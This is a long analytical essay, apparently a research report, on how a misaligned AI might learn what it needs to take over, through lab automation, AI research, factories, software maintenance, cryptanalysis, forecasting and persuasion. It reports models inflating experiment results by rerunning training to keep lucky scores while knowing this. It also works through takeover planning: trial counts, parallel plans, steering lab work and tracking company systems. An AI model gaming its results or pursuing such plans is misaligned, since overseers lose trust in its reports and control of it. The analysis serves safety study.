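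The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. An AI that could design the first factory without experiments would probably also be better at the biology than titotal expects. If the three doubtful steps always succeeded or failed together, the same guesses would give the whole plan a 19% chance of needing almost no experiments. The 99% estimate therefore looks too confident, although the plan would still probably need testing. The estimate also covers only this plan. titotal doubts that a real AI would choose this route, and does not conclude that world domination is impossible to compute.

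### Skill that nobody has written down

The history of nuclear and biological weapons programmes suggests that even experts often need tacit knowledge as well as instructions. None of titotal's five steps deals with tacit knowledge, and Yudkowsky's scenario seems to assume that suppliers and a helper can do the manual work from instructions alone.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

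MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes attempts to copy the atomic bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts how a spy gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test in 1945. The Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project. Missing skill can't account for all of the Soviet delay, since the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war.

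Dennis gives a cleaner case in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed. They had deliberately tried new designs and materials, as an AI working with an unfamiliar technology would also have to do.

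Livermore later showed how much people can learn by reading. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the lab assigned three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They only had to produce a credible design, so the exercise could not show whether they had the skill to make anything.

Simulation did not remove the need for skill either. Weapons designers insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs could not replace human judgement. Dennis reports that 10 to 30% of American nuclear tests checked whether the programs predicted explosions reliably, rather than trying out a particular weapon. It took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 good designers.

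In biology the materials are easier to obtain, so skill is a larger part of the barrier. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she describes a Soviet laboratory that recruited leading virologists, who spent about five years learning the work even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American programme told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

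*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a collection of extracts from a 2014 book, explains why documents help so little. Scientists adjust experiments as they go and don't always write the changes down, sometimes because they don't realise the changes mattered. A team also knows things that no single member knows in full. Practical skill fades without practice, and skill with one organism may be of little use with another.

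Her interviews also suggest a way to question experts. A former Soviet scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon. When she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and he concluded that it was not so simple. An expert asked whether an AI could carry out a whole plan may also say at first that it easily could, so an assessor should ask about each stage too.

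### How far the history applies to an AI

Weapons programmes fail for many reasons. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that management and the organisation of work matter alongside skill, so the length of a programme is not a measure of tacit knowledge alone. A lack of skill also does not necessarily stop a programme, and Dennis calls it a "show slower". MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly.

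Equipment can also replace some skills. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Today a laboratory buys a machine and learns to use it. In their introduction to a discussion of the 2014 book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) ask whether the book's argument will still hold for new methods of gene editing. AI has already made progress on skills that can be tested in writing. A researcher told Wiblin (2026) that AI systems scored about 45% on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting that left out hand skills, compared with 22% for experts.

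In a passage that Eden and colleagues quote, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes skills that people could explain, but usually notice only when working together, from skills that are too unconscious or complex to explain. An AI that works with scientists every day could plausibly pick up many of the explainable skills by asking questions and reading about failed attempts. For the others, it would need either practice with suitable equipment or skilled people to do the work, and those people could help only with tasks they already know how to do and agree to perform.

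Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that covert programmes learn slowly because secrecy keeps people from sharing what they know. The Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo lost skills when it moved its operations for security. A misaligned AI in an ordinary laboratory would avoid much of this problem, since its colleagues would discuss their work freely and only the AI's aim would be secret.

But those colleagues would be discussing their own project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that civilian skill transfers poorly to weapons work, citing the virologists who needed five more years. Dennis notes that India and Israel seem to have carried over some knowledge from civilian nuclear programmes. How well a skill transfers probably depends on how similar the civilian work was, and an assessor would have to check that for each skill on the list.

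### How many trials a plan needs

A plan with many steps can succeed without perfect skills or machines, but each step must be very reliable. If a plan has *k* independent steps that must all work, and each works with probability *p*, the plan succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. For a 90% chance of success, each step must work about 97.9% of the time in a five-step plan and about 99.5% of the time in a twenty-step plan.

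The AI would also need evidence that a step is that reliable. If a step fails with probability *q*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Once that chance drops to 5%, a failure rate as high as *q* is hard to believe. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *q* shows that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

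In the five-step plan, each step can fail at most 2.1% of the time, and showing this takes about 143 trials of each step without a failure. The twenty-step plan needs about 570 such trials per step. The totals are about 715 trials for the five-step plan and 11,400 for the twenty-step plan, so a plan with four times as many steps needs about sixteen times as many trials.

In practice the AI would probably need more than 143 trials. A step that barely met the standard would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail less than once in a thousand attempts. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 226. If the AI changes the design after a failure, earlier successes may no longer count, because they came from a different design.

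These figures measure the amount of testing, not how long it takes. With enough equipment, an AI could run all 143 trials at once, but each redesign would add another round of testing.

### What reduces the need for trials

An AI could accept weaker evidence about each step if it judged the plan as a whole. The figure of 143 trials per step comes from checking each step separately, which guards against the unlikely case that all five steps are as unreliable as the evidence allows. If the plan's true chance of success were below 90%, the chance of every step passing 29 trials without a failure would be below 0.9²⁹, or less than 5%. So 29 trials of each step, 145 in all, would support the same conclusion. A twenty-step plan would also need 29 trials of each step, 580 in all. This only works if the steps are independent and the trials resemble the real event.

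An AI might also accept worse odds if it expected its developers to replace it soon. If it settled for a 50% chance of success, even the separate checks would take only about 22 flawless trials of each step.

Earlier trials of the same step count one for one toward the number the AI needs. If other people have already published 120 flawless trials, the AI needs only 23 more. Sometimes planners trust their knowledge enough to skip the full test. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a test explosion. It had tested its plutonium bomb before using one, partly because nobody was sure that its method would work. According to Dennis, the country could not have produced enough uranium for a second uranium bomb before January 1946. The Hiroshima case shows that people will stake a great deal on an untested step, though one success does not show how reliable the bomb was.

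The chance to retry makes a much larger difference. If a step allows four attempts, a 62% chance of success on each gives a 97.9% chance overall, and seven flawless trials are enough to support the 62% figure. This holds only if the attempts are independent and a failure doesn't use up something irreplaceable or put people on their guard. titotal is willing to let the AI have the second factory because of this kind of reasoning.

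Running several plans at once also reduces the testing each plan needs. With three independent plans, each needs only a 54% chance of success to give a 90% chance that at least one works. Each step of a five-step plan would then need about 25 flawless trials instead of 143, for a total of about 375 across the three plans. The advantage shrinks if all three rest on the same mistaken belief, or if discovering one leads people to the others.

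### What more trials cannot fix

A trial is informative only to the extent that it resembles the real event. Pharmaceutical companies often find that a process that worked in a small laboratory sample fails at larger quantities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a difference between the trials and the real event will make a step fail. However many trials the AI runs, it can't be more than 95% confident in that step unless it makes the trials more realistic. If a plan needs five such steps to succeed, and their risks are independent, its chance of success is at most 77%.

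Another drawback of rehearsals involving people is that people remember them. An AI that fails to deceive an employee learns something from the attempt, but the employee does too and may warn others, so the next attempt takes place under different conditions. This makes repeated trials on people harder to interpret than repeated trials on an object such as a piece of metal.

Some steps can't be rehearsed, such as titotal's final step, acting everywhere at once. Nobody can stage a practice takeover to see how every government would respond. If the AI's best estimate is that such a step has a 70% chance of working, the plan's chance of success can't exceed 70%, even if every other step works. More testing of the other steps can't raise that limit, so the AI would do better to look for a plan without that step.

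That might lead the AI to a slower plan, in which it gains influence gradually and can try again after a failure. Such a plan could start with far less testing, because the AI would learn much of what it needs from each attempt. It would also give people more time to notice, and it would depend more on knowledge of software, organisations and people than of molecules.

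## What laboratory and engineering work can teach an AI

Some laboratories already let an AI choose experiments, see the results and choose again. A misaligned AI working in one would not have to arrange its own testing, because its employers would have paid for the robots, materials and measurements. But they would also have decided what the robots test, so most of what the AI could learn would concern their problem rather than its own.

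### Who controls an automated experiment

An AI learns from experiments in a loop. It proposes a test, people or robots run it, an instrument measures the result, and the AI revises its ideas before proposing another. Engineers call the loop closed if the results return to the AI and it chooses the next test itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a version in which software keeps a record of what it has learned so far, selects the next experiment and translates it into instructions for laboratory robots. A statistical program often selects the experiment. Increasingly, laboratories also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work with their software and documents. Mistakes do more harm there than in a chat window, since a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce material.

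People can give an AI control of some parts of the loop and keep control of others. The goal determines which results count as success, and the list of permitted materials limits what the AI can investigate. The design is the choice of which combinations to try, and the data are the instruments' measurements. In the tile factory, an AI might design every heating schedule and still learn nothing about colour, because the only instrument detects cracks.

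Most scientists have handed over much less than that. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked the AI what they might investigate, but once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions. An AI with this kind of work sees an enormous number of research problems, but it may never learn how an experiment turned out.

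### Six months of experiments under GPT-5

GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had much more control in a project at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked it to find a cheaper way to make one protein. The protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much a mixture has produced from its brightness. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses cells' protein-making machinery without the living cells. Its many ingredients affect one another, so the best combination is hard to predict.

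GPT-5 designed its experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus samples for comparison. A program checked that the design was physically possible. Robots in Boston then combined the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the yields, wrote notes interpreting the results, and designed the next batch.

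| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 began with no examples or results; staff adjusted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began to add ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, the best published recipe and more detailed data |
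| 5 | 62 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 6 | 128 | Staff selected designs by how well GPT-5's reasoning met criteria that human experts had written |

By the end, a gram of the protein cost $422 to make, 40% less than the $698 it cost with the best published recipe. The new recipes also made up to 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in the whole project.

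How much GPT-5 contributed to this is hard to tell. Cost and yield both improved sharply in round 4, but staff changed the DNA, the extract, the software and the reading list in that same round. Smith and colleagues also report no comparison with a human team or an ordinary statistical program using the same robots. The result shows that a general-purpose model could run a long series of experiments and finish with a better recipe than the experts had published. OpenAI's Joy Jiao had not been sure the model could design even a single experiment. She told Scientific American, for its article *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that both teams were somewhat surprised when the first results showed the mixtures had made any protein.

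The loop also needed measurements. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticised and scored each design, and staff used the scores to choose which designs to run. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. If the second model could have identified the good designs in advance, many of the plates would have been unnecessary.

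Thinking took up little of each round. GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a batch and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American, and the reaction took 20 hours. Together that is less than a day, but the last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. Most of the remaining time presumably went on making up solutions, loading the machines and working through dozens of plates. A much faster AI would have saved at most about an hour per round, so faster thinking would do little to speed up a plan that needs many such rounds in succession.

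### What GPT-5 could not choose

OpenAI and Ginkgo chose the goal, the protein, the reaction size and the comparison samples. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the robots. GPT-5 could only specify the ingredients for each well. The cell extract, the DNA and a basic solution took up 9 of the 20 microlitres in a well, and GPT-5 could fill the other 11 from a list of stocked ingredients. People prepared the ingredients and carried them to and from the machines.

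GPT-5 was supposed to choose among permitted ingredients, but it changed which ingredients were permitted by making sensible requests. In its notes, it kept suggesting ingredients that the laboratory did not stock, so many that staff asked it to rank them. Staff then bought the ones they could find for sale, which excluded most of the enzymes. Several of the additions ended up in the best recipes, so the staff had good reason to agree to the requests.

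The checking program was not perfect either. In one plate, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of the basic solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more liquid than the rules allowed. Jiao, apparently describing the same incident, recalled that the model tried to fit in as many new ingredients as it could and set the amount of water to a negative number. The laboratory ran the experiment anyway, and staff added a rule to prevent a repeat. The only other serious error was a unit conversion mistake that filled a plate with only two sugars. Two faulty plates out of 480 is a good record, and both errors look accidental.

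A misaligned AI in GPT-5's place could have used a few of the 78 mixtures on each plate for its own experiments. But even from thousands of wells, it could have learned only how the stocked ingredients affected the brightness of this one reaction. An AI that wrote its own instructions for a laboratory with more varied instruments would be much less limited.

### What the work taught beyond its goal

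GPT-5 learned things that nobody had set as a goal, including some about the chemistry. In round 5, mixtures with a large extra dose of a cheap substance that keeps acidity steady typically made 0.177 grams of protein per litre, about three times the 0.057 grams typical of mixtures without an extra dose. GPT-5 drew several such conclusions, with some human guidance, and Smith and colleagues consider them plausible but in need of further tests.

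GPT-5 also learned about the laboratory. In its early notes, it flagged that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, varying by more than 40% of the average. In response, staff changed solutions that formed solids or that the robots dispensed inaccurately, and the variation on a typical plate fell to 17%. From round 4 on, GPT-5 also received records of dispensing errors, batch numbers and how long each plate had actually reacted. Technicians pick up this sort of knowledge by working in one place for months. It is close to the tacit knowledge that weapons scientists found so hard to pass on, but here people collected it and gave it to the AI because that helped the project.

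It is less clear how far any of this applies elsewhere. The recipe with the lowest cost made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 on the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there. Another recipe did as well as the first in tubes and more than twice as well on the plates. Because moving the same liquid to a different container can change a result tenfold, an AI would be unwise to rely on that result for a different process.

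Smith and colleagues also tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins. A sensitive test detected nine of them, and six were abundant enough for a less sensitive test to detect. The recipe therefore works for some proteins that GPT-5 never worked on. The trial didn't compare it with older recipes, so it may or may not work better than they do for these proteins. OpenAI says the results still have to be shown to hold for other proteins and other versions of the method.

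General skill at designing experiments would be more useful to a misaligned AI than any specific procedure, because it could apply that skill to a plan of its own. The Ginkgo project offers no evidence about whether GPT-5 gained such skill, since nobody gave it an unrelated problem afterwards. Some newer models do improve with practice at a single task. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game on a test by the research group Epoch AI. But all ten plays were of the same game, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to a different task.

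The chemistry itself would mainly help an AI whose plan required making proteins. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity.

### Laboratory work that robots cannot do

Automation is worthwhile for procedures that a laboratory repeats thousands of times in much the same way, but much laboratory work is less repetitive. Plant biologists who have removed the walls from cells sometimes use coconut water to help the cells recover. Harsh processing spoils the water, so someone has to buy a coconut and crack it open. Nobody is likely to build a robot for this. Many such tasks may remain manual until robots can do skilled work in general, including plumbing.

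Automated laboratories are limited even for more ordinary work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that they can handle mostly chemistry experiments, and only some of those, and that work with animals is much harder. They can also be extremely expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that robots cannot make cells grow or chemicals react any faster. It argues that AI has made ideas much easier to produce while testing them remains slow and expensive, so testing is falling further behind in most fields.

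Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Even so, a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI had sped up thinking but not laboratory work.

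This backlog is an obstacle for a misaligned AI, because any test it wanted would compete for laboratory time with the tests scientists want. But the backlog also gives scientists a reason to let AI choose which tests to run. Google DeepMind describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two candidates, and an AI system called Co-Scientist picked three. In laboratory tests on liver cells, two of the AI's candidates showed a benefit and neither of his did. Five drugs are too few to show who is the better judge in general, but a scientist who can run only a few tests would understandably take the AI's next list seriously. If the AI chose among good candidates partly for its own reasons, that would be steered work.

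The shortage of laboratory time may also ease. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its automated laboratory to researchers anywhere, from $39 per run, and the US Department of Energy is paying for a laboratory with 97 robots that should open by 2030. Google DeepMind urges governments to invest in more automated laboratories. These laboratories are a sensible response to a backlog of medical and scientific ideas, but they would also give AI systems more experiments to learn from, with better instruments and fewer technicians in the room.

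### Skilled hands and written advice

For now, an AI in most laboratories depends on people to do the physical work, and its advice does not turn a beginner into a competent technician. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but again not by enough to rule out chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones might give better advice, but a beginner can still ruin a sample while following excellent instructions.

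Experienced staff are more useful to an AI and teach it more. Google DeepMind points out that models have the knowledge scientists have written down in papers and textbooks but lack tacit knowledge, such as how to get a difficult cell line to grow. Scientists have started to fill this gap by writing "skills" for AIs, which are short text files that describe how their laboratory does a particular job. Some laboratories could also give an AI their old notebooks.

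Scientists can put only what they know they know into skill files, so the files will have the same kinds of gaps as the weapons scientists' records. An AI that also sees the results can find some of these gaps, as GPT-5 did when it flagged the uneven copies. It identified a problem with the dispensing, but people still had to do the manual tests and change the solutions.

### Research on AI itself

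Research on AI avoids most of these delays because the experiments run on computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that AI agents at AI companies now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. An agent doing this work can test far more ideas than a biologist's assistant can, and it doesn't need anyone to load a machine.

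*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which running many experiments did not guarantee a discovery. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips that researchers use to train AI. Each model had to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch compared the results with those of a method that people had recently developed and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own previous mistakes.

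On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. This fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the extra time, and Sol seemed to have achieved it by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. The two models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and found very little that people did not already know.

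Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by luck. Their working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. This is a little less reassuring about covert learning than the low scores, because the models could tell a lucky result from a real one and misreported it anyway. A poor write-up therefore doesn't prove that an AI has learned nothing.

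Newer models did better, but mostly because their training data seem to have included the human method. GPT-6 Astra built its answer on a partial copy of that method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to copy it but gave up after several failed experiments. Even when the models knew the idea, they had trouble making it work.

AI agents do much better when they have a clear score to improve and can test each change within minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes in two days to researcher Andrej Karpathy's code for training a small language model. About 20 helped, together cutting the training time by around 11%, and Karpathy had not found them himself. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 also had a single number to improve and tested thousands of mixtures. Neither agent had to decide which question was worth asking, whereas a misaligned AI with an original plan would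 have to work out for itself what to measure, often without a score to track its progress.

### Factories, chips and robots

Sceptics of a fast takeover often argue that manufacturing would slow an AI down. An AI can design a new machine in an afternoon, but somebody then has to order parts, make moulds, install equipment and adjust it until the product comes out right. People have to do most of this work, and some of it is slow no matter who does it. A batch of computer chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make, because machines build up each chip in layers, through hundreds of steps. An AI testing three versions of a chip, each depending on the results of the last, would need roughly 10 to 17 months.

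Chip designers already avoid many such delays by simulating a design before anyone makes it. As with molecules, simulation would be less reliable for a machine made of unfamiliar parts.

The factory argument is about speed, and it is much weaker as a reason to think people would notice the experiments. A company will gladly retool a production line if the AI's design makes better cars. The AI then sees what breaks, which suppliers deliver on time and how far the finished parts differ from the drawings, all from work that its employer wanted. The 24 weeks matter little to an AI that can wait, and it can learn from other jobs in the meantime.

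Robots are also reducing the need for human hands. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a proof of concept, but if each attempt has an independent 96% chance of success, the robot has about an even chance of completing 17 in a row. A failure could also do more harm in a laboratory, where the robot might drop the only sample, than on a packing line, where it can pick up a dropped part and try again.

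General-purpose models are less dependable. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A real robot might do worse because of physical problems such as grit in its joints, but a few years ago it would have made little sense to give a language model this test.

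Packing parts is also much simpler than retooling a factory, where each job is different and a badly fitted machine can spoil everything that passes through it. People had built the Mercedes-Benz lines and chosen the task. But when a robot drops a part, it leaves a record of how it was holding it, and a company that wants fewer dropped parts will use those records to train the next version. Factory work could give an AI some of the manual skill that people find hardest to put into words.

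## What software, security and human-facing work can teach an AI

Most software work, like AI research, avoids the delays of laboratories and factories. An AI asked to make a web page load faster will change the code, run it and time the page, and the programmer who assigned the job will expect that measurement. The task is already an experiment, so the AI doesn't need approval for a separate one.

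Results also arrive quickly. The later rounds of experiments at Ginkgo took about three weeks each. In three weeks, a software agent whose tests take ten minutes could run about 3,000 rounds, each building on the result of the last.

The agent's findings are also more likely to apply elsewhere. A program behaves in much the same way on any computer that runs the same version with the same settings, whereas Ginkgo's cheapest recipe made about a tenth as much protein on a plate as in a tube. Thousands of companies build their products from the same free packages of code. If an agent finds out how a popular database behaves when its disk is full, that finding applies to every company that runs the same version.

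Work with people also produces results quickly, since a customer may answer a message within a minute. But the next customer may answer the same message differently, so the results are harder to apply to other people.

### Weaknesses found by computation alone

An AI can learn some things about security without interacting with anyone else's computers. For example, the published description of a cipher, a method of scrambling data, defines it completely, so an AI with enough computing power can look for a mathematical flaw using only that description. This isn't true of a kiln or a cell, which always has properties that its description leaves out.

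Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such searches. One concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for new standards. Working with one researcher, the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing.

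Mythos worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with published papers and mathematical software. Several copies of the model read the papers, proposed ideas and tested them by calculation. One copy gave up on the central idea too early, and another made it work. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about organising the project.

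For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition.

This case gives some support to the view that an AI could learn what it needs without interacting with the outside world. But the conditions were favourable, because the rules were public and complete, and Mythos could check the attack by running it.

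In the other search, Mythos improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack would still need an impossible amount of data, so researchers couldn't test it by running it and had to check the argument itself. Mythos had taken a week to find the method, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. During that month, the model's employer couldn't yet rely on the result, even though it was correct. A misaligned AI could get ahead of its overseers in this way without hiding anything.

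Mythos also underestimated its own ability. At first it declined to look for an improvement, saying that AES was too well studied, and a researcher had to keep telling it to try something difficult. An AI that underestimated itself like this would also be too cautious in planning a takeover.

Security work is a limited source of secret knowledge for an AI, because its employer normally gets the results too. Once the AI reports a flaw and the owner repairs it, knowledge of the flaw loses most of its value to an attacker. HAWK, for example, stopped being worth attacking when its designers withdrew it. A misaligned AI would gain more from flaws that people know about but are slow to repair, and from getting better at finding flaws in general.

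### What maintenance reveals about live systems

An AI that knows how a type of software can fail can learn from maintenance work where a company uses that software. It reads the settings, which list the version of each program in use, and the logs, which record what went wrong and when. It sees which warnings the staff act on and which they have learned to ignore, who has to approve a change, and how long approval usually takes. The AI needs most of this information for the job, since it can't safely update a program without knowing which version is running.

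Routine updates also let an agent see how a system responds to change. Many companies give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results before releasing it to everyone. If the update is faulty, the agent finds out how quickly people notice and how they reverse it. Some agents have exceeded their tasks, but an agent can learn this from honest mistakes without doing so.

An AI can't calculate facts about a particular company's systems and staff, and these facts go out of date as the company installs updates, changes passwords and hires people. Suppose a plan depends on 20 such facts, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing in any month. The chance that all 20 still hold is about 36% after one month and 0.2% after six.

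A maintenance job gives the AI the continuing access it needs to track such facts. The AI could look again, so it would depend less on remembering what it saw in earlier sessions. Even out-of-date settings might show how the company tends to do things.

### How much code AI now writes

An AI can learn about live systems only if people let it work on them, so the share of code that AI writes roughly measures its exposure to them. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

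*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. Claude led 26% of research and development, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision.

The jobs have also become longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Mythos could work for at least 16 hours. An agent that spends 16 hours tracing a fault sees far more of a system than one that completes a single line of code.

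These figures don't measure how much an AI learns or how fast AI development is progressing. An agent may learn less from writing thousands of lines of routine code than from investigating one strange failure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a much smaller increase than the one in code. That finding is hard for outsiders to check because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted.

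The type of code matters at least as much as the amount. 金融界 notes that Claude now takes part in preparing training data, evaluating models and auditing security. This work would be directly relevant to a misaligned AI whose plan depended on how its developer trains and tests AI systems.

Elsewhere, AIs are exposed to a wider range of work, but in less depth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, or 2.6 million changes a week. In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of organisations were using AI agents to write code for products in use. Anthropic sells such agents, and the survey figure doesn't measure how much of each organisation's code they write or which systems they can reach.

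### Predicting events by watching

An AI can learn about people by watching what they do anyway, or by testing them, which means choosing what to say or do in order to see how they respond. Forecasting contests give some idea of how much an AI can learn by watching, since contestants have to predict events without influencing them.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasters, or bots, with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, where zero is a tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places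 and six of the top ten.

Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but the standings were public. AI systems finished first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

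The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a separate, more controversial comparison with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from the rival forecasting organisation Good Judgment, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The Metaculus comparison largely avoids this problem because it uses new human forecasts every season.

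Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different doubt about ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters clearly beat that price. A forecaster could therefore do well on these questions just by copying the market.

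Even so, an AI that forecasts about as well as professionals could use this skill to choose when to act. The skill would help much less with predicting how people would respond to the AI's own actions. One question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which a forecaster can estimate from many earlier quarters. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would have no earlier AI takeovers to learn from, and it couldn't look up its plan's chances on a prediction market.

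### Testing what persuades people

An AI has to talk to people to learn how they respond to its own words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

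| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
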